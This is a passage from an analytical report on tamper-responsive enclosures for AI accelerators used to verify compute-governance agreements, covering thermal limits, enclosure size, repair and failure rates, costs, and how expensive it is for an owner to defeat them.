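El-Hadedy (2026), in *WADJET*, built a related system on a working chip. An outside authority approves each job, and a gate in front of a small accelerator starts the job only if it is complete, unaltered and new. In tests with a language model, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 jobs that were altered or sent a second time. It added about 10 microseconds per job, or about 2 milliseconds per pass through the model, which takes 210 jobs.

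El-Hadedy's results are good evidence that hardware can enforce permissions against hostile software. They provide little evidence about whether it can do so against an owner with tools, because El-Hadedy excludes physical attacks and assumes that only trusted people can reset the gate. A reset would clear the gate's key and its memory of past jobs.

Ansari cites Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for paying customers, and a similar RAND proposal in which an accelerator falls to 1 percent of its performance when its licence expires. Petrie's version would need substantial infrastructure at scale. For 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, daily renewal would require a billion signatures a day, or about 11,600 a second. The random numbers alone would take up 160 kilobytes per chip. Petrie gives a lower estimate of about 10 kilobytes, but acknowledges that even this could raise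 fears of data theft in data centres deliberately kept offline.

### Automatic disablement or evidence alone

False alarms matter much more if the response is permanent. If the devices only recorded an alarm, the verifier could examine them and perhaps return most of them to service. If they destroyed themselves, the owner of a fleet of 100,000 would lose 100 working accelerators a year at the false-alarm rate assumed earlier.

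Petrie and Aarne suggest several sensors that can each trigger the response, so that an intruder cannot succeed by defeating only one. Adding sensors also increases the number of false alarms. With five independent sensors, each producing one false alarm per thousand devices a year, the fleet would lose about 500 accelerators annually. Requiring two sensors to agree would prevent most of these losses, but an intruder could then trigger one sensor without setting off the response.

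Expired licences are easier to fix because the authoriser can issue new ones. Petrie would make each licence last for days, to leave time to repair a broken network connection. But the allowance returns to zero whenever a chip restarts, so a power cut during a network failure would stop the whole data centre until someone delivered new licences. A design flaw could also block legitimate use of every chip of that model, and losing all copies of the signing key would disable them permanently.

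Whoever controls the licences could also abuse them. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a hardware kill switch is a single point of failure beyond the user's control and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this argument, but the risk is real. The objection applies less to an enclosure that responds only to physical intrusion, because nobody can trigger the response remotely without a flaw in the sensors or their software.

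Sharing control among states reduces the risk of abuse but does not remove it. If every state has to sign each licence, no state can authorise forbidden use alone, but any one of them can shut down all the chips by refusing to sign. If only a majority has to sign, a hostile majority can still shut them down. Ansari considers disabling chips remotely politically speculative for this reason and reports that no one has designed such shared control in detail.

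Buyers are already suspicious of kill switches. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* reports that in 2025 China's internet regulator demanded documents from NVIDIA about an alleged remote kill switch in its H20 chips, and that NVIDIA denied there was one. A state with such fears is unlikely to welcome chips that a rival is officially able to disable.

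American lawmakers have also moved away from kill switches. An early version of the Chip Security Act would have had the government assess whether chips also needed a kill switch or a way to reduce their performance, according to Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. In June 2026, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed chip-security rules for the annual defence bill and specified that nothing in them directs the government to require a kill switch. But it allows on-site audits, and rules under it could require reports of tampering.

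Even requirements to gather evidence meet resistance from industry. The American semiconductor industry's association has called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", although a congressman says NVIDIA privately told him they could be implemented, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In November 2026 the act was still one of three chip-security bills that might become part of the Senate's defence bill.

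Owners would probably accept tamper evidence more readily than automatic disablement, since a false alarm would lead to an investigation but not necessarily the loss of the chip. As an intermediate option, licences that expire would let the parties stop a suspect chip without destroying it. Permanent destruction is easiest to justify where one opened device could do serious harm, for example by revealing a stolen model, though erasing the key may be enough in such cases.

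## Fitting an enclosure around a hot, dense AI accelerator

Most tamper-responsive enclosures protect electronics that give off little heat. IBM's 4769 card draws at most about 23 watts. A larger Level 3-certified security module from Futurex is rated at 225 watts, but its box is 9 centimetres high, 48 wide and 57 deep, with plenty of room for air. An Nvidia B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts, according to Petrie and Aarne. That is about 50 times as much as the IBM card, from an area of silicon smaller than a playing card.

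AI servers also pack these chips closely together. Nvidia's NVL72 rack contains 72 accelerators, which at 1,200 watts each would give off 86 kilowatts. The server manufacturer Supermicro has begun shipping the newest version, which uses Nvidia's Rubin accelerators (ServerNews, *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт*, 2026). It has 18 trays, each about 4.4 centimetres high, with four accelerators and two ordinary processors. Even if each new accelerator gave off no more heat than a B200, four of them would give off 4,800 watts, or 21 times the Futurex rating in half the height. Spreading the chips out to make room for an enclosure would require longer cables, which are more expensive and increase delays.

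Connections are the other difficulty, because every cable and conductor makes a gap in the barrier that the designer has to protect. The IBM card needs only a flat cable that leaves between the folds of its mesh. An Nvidia H100, which is two generations older than Rubin, exchanges up to 900 gigabytes a second with other accelerators over NVLink connections and 128 gigabytes a second with the rest of the server. Power is also harder to bring in, because 1,200 watts at 48 volts requires 25 amperes and therefore thick conductors.

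### Why a plastic mesh cannot cover the chip

The usual way to cool the hottest accelerators is to press a cold plate, a metal block with liquid flowing through it, against the chip. If a mesh covered the whole circuit board and the cold plate stayed outside, all the heat would have to pass through the mesh.

The temperature difference across a flat layer is

ΔT = q · t / k

where q is the heat flow per unit of area, t is the layer's thickness and k is its thermal conductivity. The B200 has two large pieces of silicon. If each measures about 8 square centimetres, 1,200 watts passes through 16 square centimetres, which is 75 watts per square centimetre or 750,000 watts per square metre. Plastics typically have a conductivity of about 0.2 watts per metre per degree. For the capacitive cover described earlier, which is 0.243 millimetres thick, the result is

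ΔT = 750,000 × 0.000243 / 0.2 ≈ 900 °C

The chip would fail long before it got that hot. The formula treats the cover as solid plastic and ignores its copper tracks and shields, which conduct heat well. Even if copper made up half the thickness, the temperature difference would still be about 450 °C. Potting is worse, because the 5-millimetre layer of heat-conducting epoxy that Götte and Scheuermann used as an example warms by 2 °C per watt, or 2,400 °C at full power.

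Spreading the heat over a larger area reduces the temperature difference, but not enough. If a perfect heat spreader distributed 1,200 watts evenly over a cover measuring 14 by 14 centimetres, the difference would fall to about 74 °C. Reducing it to 10 °C would require a cover of about 38 by 38 centimetres for a single accelerator.

Chips are also getting hotter. If a later accelerator gave off 2,000 watts from the same area, each of these temperature differences would increase by two-thirds.

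### Four ways to get the heat out

Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that works with both air and liquid cooling and adds little thermal resistance. They write that the barrier can either lie between the chip and the cold plate or surround both. If it surrounds both, liquid or air has to carry the heat out through the wall.

A barrier under the cold plate must be very thin or conduct heat very well. The table shows how much each layer would raise the temperature of a 1,200-watt chip. The conductivity of the ceramic coating is an assumption, and the figure for aluminium nitride, a ceramic used in power electronics, is a typical value.

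| Layer between chip and cold plate | Thickness | Conductivity, W/(m·K) | Added temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic cover | 0.243 mm | 0.2 | 900 °C |
| Very thin plastic film | 0.0013 mm | 0.2 | 5 °C |
| Ceramic coating as thin as the Philips one | 0.006 mm | 1 | 4.5 °C |
| Aluminium nitride | 0.243 mm | 170 | 1 °C |

Heat therefore rules out ordinary plastic in this position, but not every material. A mesh of fine tracks inside a ceramic sheet might work if the sheet didn't crack under the pressure of the cold plate or when the chip expanded. A coating could also be thin enough, but the Philips coating works only on the side of the chip with the sensors, and the cold plate usually touches the other side.

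This arrangement keeps the cold plate and its pipes outside the barrier, so a technician could fix a leak without opening the enclosure.

If the barrier also surrounds the cold plate, pipes can carry the coolant through the barrier, and the openings can be fairly small. Water that warms by 10 °C in the cold plate can remove 1,200 watts at a flow of 1.7 litres a minute, which a pipe 1 centimetre wide can easily carry. But a 1-centimetre opening is more than 30 times as wide as the holes that the capacitive cover is meant to detect. Someone could disconnect the hose, push a tool into the pipe and try to cut through the pipe's wall from inside.

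Petrie and Aarne suggest protecting the opening with a layer that lets liquid through but blocks tools, such as a metal plate full of narrow channels. About 1,100 channels, each 0.3 millimetres wide, have the same total cross-sectional area as the pipe. If the plate were 1 centimetre thick, pushing the water through it would take only about 0.01 bar of extra pressure. However, dirt might clog the channels, and the designer would still need a way to detect damage to the plate.

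Alternatively, the liquid inside the enclosure can circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat to the data centre's coolant through a heat exchanger in the wall, so that no pipe leads from the outside to the electronics. By the formula above, a copper plate 1 millimetre thick and 10 centimetres square would add only 0.3 °C, though moving heat between the metal and the liquid on each side would add more.

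The heat exchanger is a large area of metal without a mesh, so the device needs another way to detect drilling through it. A pressure sensor in the inner loop might do this, since a hole would let the two liquids mix. The inner loop also needs a pump, and when it wears out, nobody can replace it without opening the enclosure.

Air cooling needs much larger openings than water cooling. Air that warms by 15 °C has to flow at about 70 litres a second to remove 1,200 watts, compared with 0.03 litres a second for the water. Petrie and Aarne propose passing the air through a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path into the enclosure. Radio antennas inside would sense the foam's exact shape, so cutting a path through it would set off the alarm.

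The experiments with Anti-Tamper Radio raise doubts about this proposal. Foam at the wall could lie in the radio's blind zone, and the fans would disturb the measurements. The foam would have to be thick or close to the antennas, and the system would have to distinguish damaged foam from a turning fan.

### Hot coolant and failed pumps

Nvidia's newest servers, the Rubin generation, have no fans and use liquid to cool every chip and networking component, according to *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (Parker, 2026) on the company's blog. An enclosure around such a server needs no openings for air, and fans would not interfere with a radio sensor inside it.

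The same servers can run on coolant as warm as 45 °C, which saves the energy needed to chill it but makes tamper sensing harder. IBM specifies its 4769 card for surroundings of at most 40 °C, and Garb and colleagues designed their wiretap code for at most 35 °C. In a hotter device, many of the capacitive cover's readings could fall into the wrong bin.

The coolant may also help, since a liquid keeps its surroundings at a steadier temperature than air. A device that derives its key at start-up would do so before the accelerators warm up, when the mesh is close to the coolant's temperature. But a data centre that relies on outdoor air to cool the liquid would have warmer coolant in summer than in winter. The designer would have to allow for that range, or the owner would have to hold the coolant at a fixed temperature and give up some of the energy saved by using outdoor air.

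A pump failure is more dangerous because, without flowing liquid, a chip that gives off 1,200 watts would heat half a kilogram of copper by about 6 °C a second. IBM's 4770 card erases its keys above 90 °C. If an accelerator's enclosure had the same limit and normally ran at 60 °C, it would erase its keys about five seconds after the pump failed. The device would therefore have to cut the accelerator's power as soon as the temperature began to rise, just as IBM's cards stop working before they get hot enough to erase their keys.

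One fault could otherwise affect many accelerators. Supermicro's coolant unit for the new racks can remove 1.8 megawatts of heat, the output of about 1,500 accelerators at 1,200 watts each. If it stopped and the enclosures reacted too late, the owner would lose as many keys in a minute as a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would lose to ordinary false alarms in 15 years, at the rate assumed earlier.

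### Chip, board, tray or rack

Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures of every size from a single chip to a whole rack. The next table compares them for an owner who wants to open 2,048 accelerators, the number in the DeepSeek example. The surface areas assume a chip package 7 centimetres square, a board that fits between two of the capacitive covers, a tray 80 centimetres deep and a rack 2.2 metres high.

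| Enclosure around | Accelerators inside | Surface to protect | Enclosures to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip package | 1 | 0.01 m² | 2,048 |
| One board | 1 | 0.04 m² | 2,048 |
| One tray | 4 | 0.9 m² | 512 |
| One rack | 72 | 9 m² | 29 |

Large enclosures are easier for the owner to defeat because there are fewer to open and each has more surface where a flaw could occur. A small, skilled team could open 29 racks and spend weeks on each one. If the protection is in the chip's own wiring, tampering with it takes specialised equipment such as a focused ion beam, and the owner would have to succeed 2,048 times.

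But the verifier's work also becomes easier. A fleet of 100,000 accelerators fills about 1,390 racks. If each rack took one inspector an hour, ten inspectors could examine them all in less than four weeks instead of relying on a sample.

False alarms would affect about the same number of accelerators whether chips are enclosed individually or by the rack, if each enclosure has the same chance of one. At one false alarm per thousand enclosures a year, 100,000 individually enclosed chips would produce 100 a year, each affecting one accelerator. Enclosing the same chips in racks of 72 would produce one or two, each affecting 72 accelerators. In practice, a rack enclosure would probably have more false alarms than a chip enclosure, because it needs more sensors and a much larger mesh.

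The choice of boundary also determines how much data crosses the wall, where an intruder could read or change it. Petrie and Aarne estimate the computation needed to encrypt this data on an H100, assuming about 75 simple operations per byte.

| Connection to encrypt | Data per second | Share of the chip's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Processor to its memory | 3,000 GB | 11% |
| Accelerator to accelerator (NVLink) | 900 GB | 3% |
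| Accelerator to the rest of the server (PCIe) | 128 GB | 0.5% |

Memory traffic crosses the boundary only if the enclosure covers the processor but not the memory chips beside it. Enclosing the memory too avoids the largest encryption load. If the enclosure surrounds a whole rack, traffic between its 72 accelerators also stays inside, and only the connections to other racks need encryption. Dedicated encryption circuits would use less of the chip than these estimates suggest.

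Some of this encryption is becoming standard. VentureBeat describes encryption across a whole rack in Nvidia's Rubin systems, but says the attestation has to "hold up in production". Encrypted links would protect the cables between enclosures, but the enclosures would still be needed because an owner who can get inside an accelerator may be able to read its keys.

Petrie and Aarne's own design, named flexHEG after the "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" in their title, also works better with some boundaries than with others. They would place the monitoring processor on the only path by which data enters or leaves the enclosure, an arrangement they call an interlock. The easiest way to add an interlock to existing servers would be to replace the network interface controller, which connects accelerators to the wider network. Current controllers handle up to 100 gigabytes a second.

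In an NVL72 rack, however, the accelerators exchange most of their data over NVLink, which bypasses the network controllers. A controller could therefore monitor everything that leaves a sealed rack, but it would miss the NVLink traffic that leaves a sealed board. An enclosure around a single accelerator would need another interlock that could handle nine times as much data.

Larger enclosures are also quicker to introduce, because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip. A third party could build a sealed tray or rack to the standard dimensions that manufacturers already use. Changes inside the accelerator need the manufacturer's help. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding them to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of about four to eight years.

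If the enclosure is added later, an owner could also divert or modify some accelerators on the way from the factory to the company that encloses them. A chip-level barrier can be in place much earlier. Petrie and Aarne suggest using both, so that an intruder who gets through the enclosure still has to bring delicate equipment into a cramped space and defeat the barrier around the chip.

### What to do when an accelerator breaks

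Once an enclosure is closed, it would be safest never to open it again. How practical this is depends on how often accelerators fail.

The Llama 3 training run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, which gives a rough upper limit on how often accelerators fail permanently. If every interruption had been a permanent fault in one of the 16,000 accelerators, about 20 percent of the accelerators would have failed in a year. The true rate must have been lower, because planned maintenance, software and other components caused some of the interruptions, and a restart can fix others. These figures date from 2024, and racks of liquid-cooled Rubin accelerators may fail more or less often.

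The table therefore uses three annual failure rates, p. For each rate, it shows the chance that at least one of the n accelerators in an enclosure fails within a year, which is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Annual failure rate | 1 accelerator | Tray of 4 | Rack of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 8% | 77% |
| 9% | 9% | 31% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 59% | Almost 100% |

Even at the lowest failure rate, a sealed rack will probably contain a broken accelerator within a year. At 9 percent, it would contain six or seven on average. These figures exclude failures of processors, pumps, switches and power supplies.

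With one accelerator per enclosure, repairs are simple. A technician removes the whole unit, hands it to the verifier unopened and installs a new one. The owner loses only an accelerator that had already failed. For this to work, the coolant and power connectors have to be outside the barrier. Any other part that wears out and contains no secrets should also be outside, as IBM did when it put its batteries outside the mesh.

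The same approach wastes many working chips if each enclosure contains several. Suppose an owner with 100,000 accelerators in sealed trays of four replaced each tray as soon as one accelerator failed. At a failure rate of 9 percent, the owner would discard about 7,900 trays in the first year, along with about 24,000 accelerators that still worked. If the software could run on three of the four accelerators, the owner would have to replace only about 4 percent of the trays.

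Petrie and Aarne propose building in spare capacity, as solid-state drive manufacturers do with memory. A sealed rack would contain more accelerators than the owner needs, and working ones would take over from those that fail. Spares produce no heat while switched off, but they take up space and need their own pipes.

The number of spares depends mainly on how long the rack has to stay closed. If 9 percent of accelerators fail each year, the owner can be 99 percent sure that at least 60 of the 72 will still work after one year, but only about 35 after five years. A rack sealed for five years would therefore need about as many spares as accelerators in use, or a much lower failure rate.

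Spares also have to suit the network's layout. In an NVL72, accelerators communicate through central switches, so the rest can keep working when one fails. Google's TPUs pass data to their neighbours in a grid, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a single failure in the grid causes routing problems.

The remaining option is to open the enclosures for repair while the verifier watches. With 100,000 accelerators and a 9 percent annual failure rate, about 25 would fail each day. If the owner let failures accumulate and opened each rack twice a year, the verifier would have to supervise about eight openings a day, and each rack would have about three dead accelerators by each visit. This may be manageable for one large site with permanent inspectors. But every supervised repair ends with a new fingerprint or key, and the owner would have thousands of chances a year to slip something past a tired inspector.

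### A boundary around the whole data centre

If the boundary is the building, technicians can replace accelerators without opening any enclosure, and the cooling system stays as it is. Petrie and Aarne mention this as the extreme case of a large enclosure. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes how the verifier could monitor the cables connecting such a building to the outside.

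A device on every incoming and outgoing data cable would compute hashes of the traffic, which are short values that change if any of the data changes, and send them to the verifier. The owner keeps the data itself. Later the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the owner has to send the matching data to a separate facility, which repeats the computation to check the results. The owner can use an optical splitter to check that the line to the verifier carries only hashes.

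Cankaya and colleagues designed the system for data centres with at least 100,000 accelerators. Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other, so the design avoids the problem of who makes the enclosures.

However, monitoring the cables is meant to stop results from leaving unnoticed, and it doesn't directly stop the owner from running a forbidden computation. The system also relies on physical surveillance of the site, and Cankaya and colleagues leave the problem of hidden transmitters to others. A trained model can fit on a portable drive, so guards would have to check everyone who left the building. The verifier would in effect replace thousands of small barriers with one large one that people go through every day.

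### The nearest precedents

The closest product on the market to a tamper-responsive AI server is the ENFORCER SRX1, made by Private Machines, a company in New York. HashiCorp's partner page, *Private Machines*, calls it the first "cloud-ready server" with Level 4 certification. According to CyberSecTools' product directory entry, *Private Machines ENFORCER*, the company originally developed the system for the United States Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. The server contains several sealed units called ENFORCER R1, each with its own computer.

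Private Machines' *FIPS 140-2 Security Policy* (2021) describes the R1 as an inner metal box, completely wrapped in a membrane, inside an outer metal box. A security microcontroller constantly sends a random signal through the membrane and checks what comes back. If the membrane breaks, the returning signal is wrong and the microcontroller erases its keys. The microcontroller also monitors temperature and voltage, and its chip has its own protective shield. An external battery supplies power when the unit is off, and two ribbon cables carry all the connections.

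The inner box can hold an ordinary server motherboard with up to 256 gigabytes of memory and several solid-state drives, far more than the small processor in an IBM card. This shows that a company can build a membrane around a general-purpose computer and sell it. Private Machines refuses to restore units after a tamper event. If someone else restarted one, it would lack the manufacturer's signed certificates.

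The Level 4 certificate does not cover that computer, however, because NIST's requirements exclude it. The certificate remains valid only while the computer stays switched off. The first time anyone turns it on, the unit permanently records that it has lost its certification, erases most of its keys and lights a blue lamp. The membrane still protects the computer after that, but the combination is uncertified, and a buyer who reads "Level 4 certified server" could easily assume otherwise. The certification also provides no evidence of how the membrane copes with the heat of a working computer, which is the most important issue for accelerators.

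NIST's *Certificate #3932* (2021) confirms the Level 4 rating and dates it to May 2021. sec-certs' *ENFORCER R1* lists its expiry as 23 May 2026. Its successor, the R2, was awaiting review under the newer FIPS 140-3 in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025 that IBM and Private Machines sold the only four devices with the highest rating, and that neither company published much about how its protection works. Nobody had publicly broken the current models, but Petrie and Aarne thought states could probably defeat even the best enclosures and found it hard to estimate the cost per device.

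The start-up TamperSec is working on protecting AI accelerators. In a job advertisement on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h writes that the company develops enclosures for AI hardware that prevent changes as small as a few nanometres to the chips. The enclosures are meant to protect confidential data and model weights, and to stop anyone from disabling governance mechanisms on the chip. The advertised work included designing and prototyping sensor layers and conductive tracks, so the enclosure probably resembles the meshes described earlier.

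An advertisement is weak evidence for such an ambitious claim. The claim is more plausible if it means that the enclosure keeps chip-editing machines away. An intruder who wants to edit a chip must first bring a large machine close to it, so the barrier doesn't need to detect a change of a few nanometres in itself, which would be difficult. Cankaya and colleagues list TamperSec's enclosures among the proposed ways to verify AI agreements, alongside monitoring chips in the memory.

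Work on flexHEG has advanced further on monitoring than on enclosures. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures an accelerator's power consumption in fine detail, which helps identify what kind of computation it is running. A 2025 talk on flexHEG at BSides Las Vegas, a security conference, was about destroying an accelerator after tampering.

Nobody has published a test of a tamper-responsive enclosure around an AI accelerator running at full power. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. A convincing test would have to run enclosed accelerators at 1,200 watts or more for many months, with coolant at 45 °C and deliberate pump failures, and count the false alarms. Independent laboratories would then have to attack those enclosures, because a mesh that has spent a year in the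 heat may miss holes that a new one would detect.

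## What tamper-responsive enclosures cost

The prices of IBM's bank security cards are the closest thing to a market price for strong tamper protection. *IBM Tweaks More Power Systems Peripherals* (Prickett Morgan, 2016) gives $12,000 for the 4767 and $9,250 for the older 4765, both Level 4 designs. These prices also cover processors, software and IBM's profit. If the mesh, potting, sensors and assembly made up a tenth of the 4767's price, they would cost $1,200.

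Prices of other security modules are a poor guide to physical protection. A reseller's list for American public bodies, *SLED TECH CONTRACT*, prices a Thales Luna S700 network security module at $30,450 and a Thales key-management appliance with no security module inside at $49,980. Competition between makers of flexible printed circuits should keep down the price of covers like the capacitive one.

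Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers would tolerate an extra cost of 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulations require it, and 20 percent if leaders strongly support the scheme. For a $30,000 accelerator, that is $300 to $600, $1,500, and $6,000 respectively. This budget has to cover the monitoring hardware as well as the enclosure.

Certification is mostly a fixed cost, so its effect on the price of each unit depends on how many are sold. If testing a design cost $1 million, a company selling 1,000 units would have to add $1,000 to the price of each, but a company selling 100,000 would have to add only $10. The manufacturer may have to pay more than once. IBM's 4769 card has had at least two Level 4 certificates, NIST's *Certificate #4553* and *Certificate #4079*, for versions with different software. *Certificate #4079* has already expired, and *Certificate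 #4553* had a sunset date in September 2026. O'Gara and colleagues suggest extending Levels 3 and 4 with requirements for high-performance chips and for leaks through power use and radio emissions, which would have to be written before a laboratory could test an accelerator against them.

### The yearly cost of one accelerator

Suppose an owner has 100,000 accelerators that cost $30,000 each and last five years, and seals each one permanently in its own enclosure. The yearly cost per accelerator has five parts. Most of the inputs are assumptions, so the ranking of the parts is more reliable than the total.

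**Enclosure.** At $1,000, in line with the guess for the IBM card, it costs $200 a year.

**False triggering.** If false alarms permanently disable 0.1 percent of the accelerators each year, the average loss is $30.

Sealing accelerators prevents technicians from repairing them. If 9 percent fail each year and technicians could have repaired half of those, the operator must scrap an additional 4.5 percent of the fleet each year, which costs $1,350.

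If the enclosure and monitoring slow an accelerator by 1 percent, the owner loses about $70 a year. This assumes the accelerator costs about $6,840 a year, including $6,000 for the hardware and $840 for electricity. The electricity figure is for a chip that draws 1,200 watts and uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

**Inspection.** Ten full-time inspectors at $200,000 each, including travel and overheads, cost $20 per accelerator.

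The total is $1,670 a year, or $8,350 over five years, which is 28 percent of the accelerator's price. That is more than the 20 percent that Petrie and Aarne would expect even with strong support from leaders. Lost repairs account for about four-fifths of the total. Without them, it would be $320 a year, or about 5 percent of the price over five years.

The figure for lost repairs is probably too high because it values every failed accelerator at the price of a new one. If an accelerator's value falls steadily to zero over five years, the average failed one is worth $15,000 and the yearly loss is $675. Even then, lost repairs cost more than three times as much as the enclosure. If failed accelerators are valued as new, the enclosure becomes the largest cost only once the failure rate falls to about 1.3 percent.

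Sealing several accelerators together costs much more. In the earlier example of permanently sealed trays of four, the owner discarded about 24,000 working accelerators in the first year. Spread over the fleet, the loss is $7,200 per accelerator, more than the value of a year of the hardware's life.

The performance figure is the least certain. Ansari calls the performance loss from passing all of a chip's data through a monitoring processor an open engineering question that the published literature has not addressed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator would use 3 percent of its computing power if it had to encrypt all its NVLink traffic itself. That computing power would cost about $205 a year. Dedicated encryption circuits would reduce this cost.

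### Supervised repairs and evidence alone

An owner who can have enclosures opened under supervision avoids most of the cost of lost repairs. If each opening uses up a $1,000 enclosure and takes two inspectors two hours, at about $500 in wages, repairing 4.5 percent of the accelerators this way costs $68 per accelerator a year instead of $1,350. If an alarm erases keys but leaves the chip working, the verifier can also examine a falsely triggered device and enrol it again, so false alarms cost about $2.

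A design that only records evidence needs no battery or destructive mechanism, so this example assumes that the enclosure costs $300. It also assumes that the verifier needs three times as many inspectors, because they have to examine more of the evidence in person.

| Yearly cost per accelerator | Sealed permanently | Opened under supervision | Evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | $200 | $200 | $60 |
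| False triggering | $30 | $2 | $1 |
| Lost or supervised repairs | $1,350 | $68 | $36 |
| Cooling and performance | $70 | $70 | $70 |
| Inspection | $20 | $20 | $60 |
| Total | $1,670 | $360 | $227 |
| Five-year total as a share of the price | 28% | 6% | 4% |

The enclosure becomes the largest cost when repairs are supervised. If the design relies on tamper evidence alone, the costs of performance, the enclosure and inspection are about equal, and small changes in the assumptions would change their order. Both options come close to the 5 percent that Petrie and Aarne think developers would tolerate under regulation, but exceed the ordinary limit of 1 to 2 percent.

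The savings from supervised repairs could pay for much better supervision. For 100,000 accelerators, the difference between $1,350 and $68 is about $128 million a year, enough to employ 640 more inspectors, while supervising the repairs would take only about ten. Several inspectors from rival states could therefore watch every opening and examine the device before and after. Failed units could also be brought to one or two repair depots, which would be easier to watch than every data centre. These measures would reduce the risk that a technician enrols a modified device, though the inspectors would still have to recognise the modification.

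The cheapest option also protects against less, so its lower cost is a saving only if the agreement concerns past use.

### The attacker's cost per device

Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat today's best enclosures. Even so, the cost of opening each additional device, which is unknown, matters more than whether a state can open one. An owner may need to open only one device to steal a model, but thousands or even millions to escape licensing rules.

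An attacker first has to develop a method, which costs F however many devices the attacker later opens. Each attempt then costs c and succeeds with probability s. If a failed attempt ruins a device worth V, the average cost of obtaining n working devices is

F/n + c/s + (1/s − 1) · V

per device. The first term shrinks as the attacker opens more devices, but the other two do not.

Suppose developing a method costs $50 million and each accelerator is worth $30,000. The table compares a delicate method, which costs $5,000 per attempt and works half the time, with a routine one, which costs $1,000 per attempt and works nine times out of ten.

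| Devices needed | Delicate method, cost per device | Routine method, cost per device |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About $50 million | About $50 million |
| 2,048 | $64,400 | $28,900 |
| 100,000 | $40,500 | $4,900 |

A public demonstration on one device would look the same whether the method was delicate or routine. For a forbidden training run on 100,000 accelerators, however, the delicate method costs more than buying the accelerators again, while the routine one adds only about a sixth to their price. Because a single successful break would reveal little about this difference, a verifier who wants to discourage large-scale cheating should pay laboratories to open 20 or 50 devices and report the success rate and the time and cost of each attempt.

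The owner will also compare the cost of opening an enclosure with the cost of getting unmonitored computing power another way. If smuggled accelerators without enclosures are available for $45,000, few owners would spend $64,400 to open a governed one. The enclosures have to withstand much more determined attacks if almost every new accelerator is governed.

Designs that make every device different, such as the GORE envelope with its random track layout, raise the cost of each attempt. A flaw that all units share lowers it, because an attacker who finds the flaw can use it on every unit, and one state can sell the method to another. The protection also has to penalize failed attempts heavily. If a failed attempt only erases a key that the owner doesn't need, the last term in the formula is zero.

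Besides money, an attacker needs time and people to open thousands of devices. If each attempt occupied a workbench for a day, an attacker using the delicate method on 50 benches would need about 82 days to get 2,048 working accelerators. The risk of a whistleblower grows with the number of people involved, but that risk does not always deter cheating. Petrie and Aarne point out that dozens of employees took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

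Petrie and Aarne cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent for deterring secret violations by making them more difficult and expensive. The precedent is not encouraging, because the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining the convention. A state will accept great difficulty and expense to cheat if the gain is large enough.

### Development time and chip generations

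Developing an enclosure is cheap compared with the cost of a large fleet of accelerators. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside group could develop their whole flexHEG system for $10 million to $100 million. That is $100 to $1,000 per accelerator when spread over 100,000 accelerators, or $10 to $100 when spread over a million. Their separate estimates for the parts total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, including 2 to 10 for the tamper-evident enclosure.

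The enclosure figure looks optimistic. It covers adapting existing methods such as seals, locks and cameras, and a new kind of barrier would cost more. O'Gara and colleagues expect that adapting secure enclosures to AI chips may take substantial work, because much of the research concerns smart cards and small controllers. AI chips use hundreds of watts and combine several pieces of silicon in one package.

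Extra money can add engineering work more easily than it can shorten the schedule. Most published estimates of the time needed overlap, although they cover different amounts of work. The longest includes four years for the new chips to come into widespread use.

| What the estimate covers | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident chips | 1–5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| "Tamper-proof" chips that destroy themselves | 1–5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
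| A complete flexHEG system | 2–5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| A tamper-evident enclosure ready for use | 1–3 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| flexHEG, if it is easy to add to existing hardware | 2–4 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| Computation meters built into chips, including widespread use | 5.5–8 years | Ansari |

Scher and Thiergart also estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Two years later, no one has published a test of an enclosure around an accelerator running at full power. The estimate assumed strong political support, which never came, so the lack of a published test doesn't refute it. But it does make Petrie and Aarne's goal of large-scale use by 2027 very unlikely.

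Protection inside the chip has to fit the manufacturer's schedule. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets requirements for protecting AI models against state attackers, tells buyers to specify tamper protection in their contracts while the manufacturer is still designing the chip. It is too late after tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. Petrie and Aarne mention reports that Nvidia takes about three years to bring a major design change to market, so if it began one now, the first protected chips would arrive around the end of 2029. By their estimate of how long older chips remain useful, unprotected chips could still train frontier models until 2032 or 2033.

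An enclosure around a tray or rack avoids this wait but can cause a shorter one. A $30,000 accelerator with a five-year life loses $500 of its value for every month it sits in a warehouse. If fitting and testing the enclosure took two months, the delay would cost as much as the enclosure. The developer therefore has to work on the enclosure before the new server goes on sale, which requires drawings and heat measurements that the manufacturer may prefer to keep secret.

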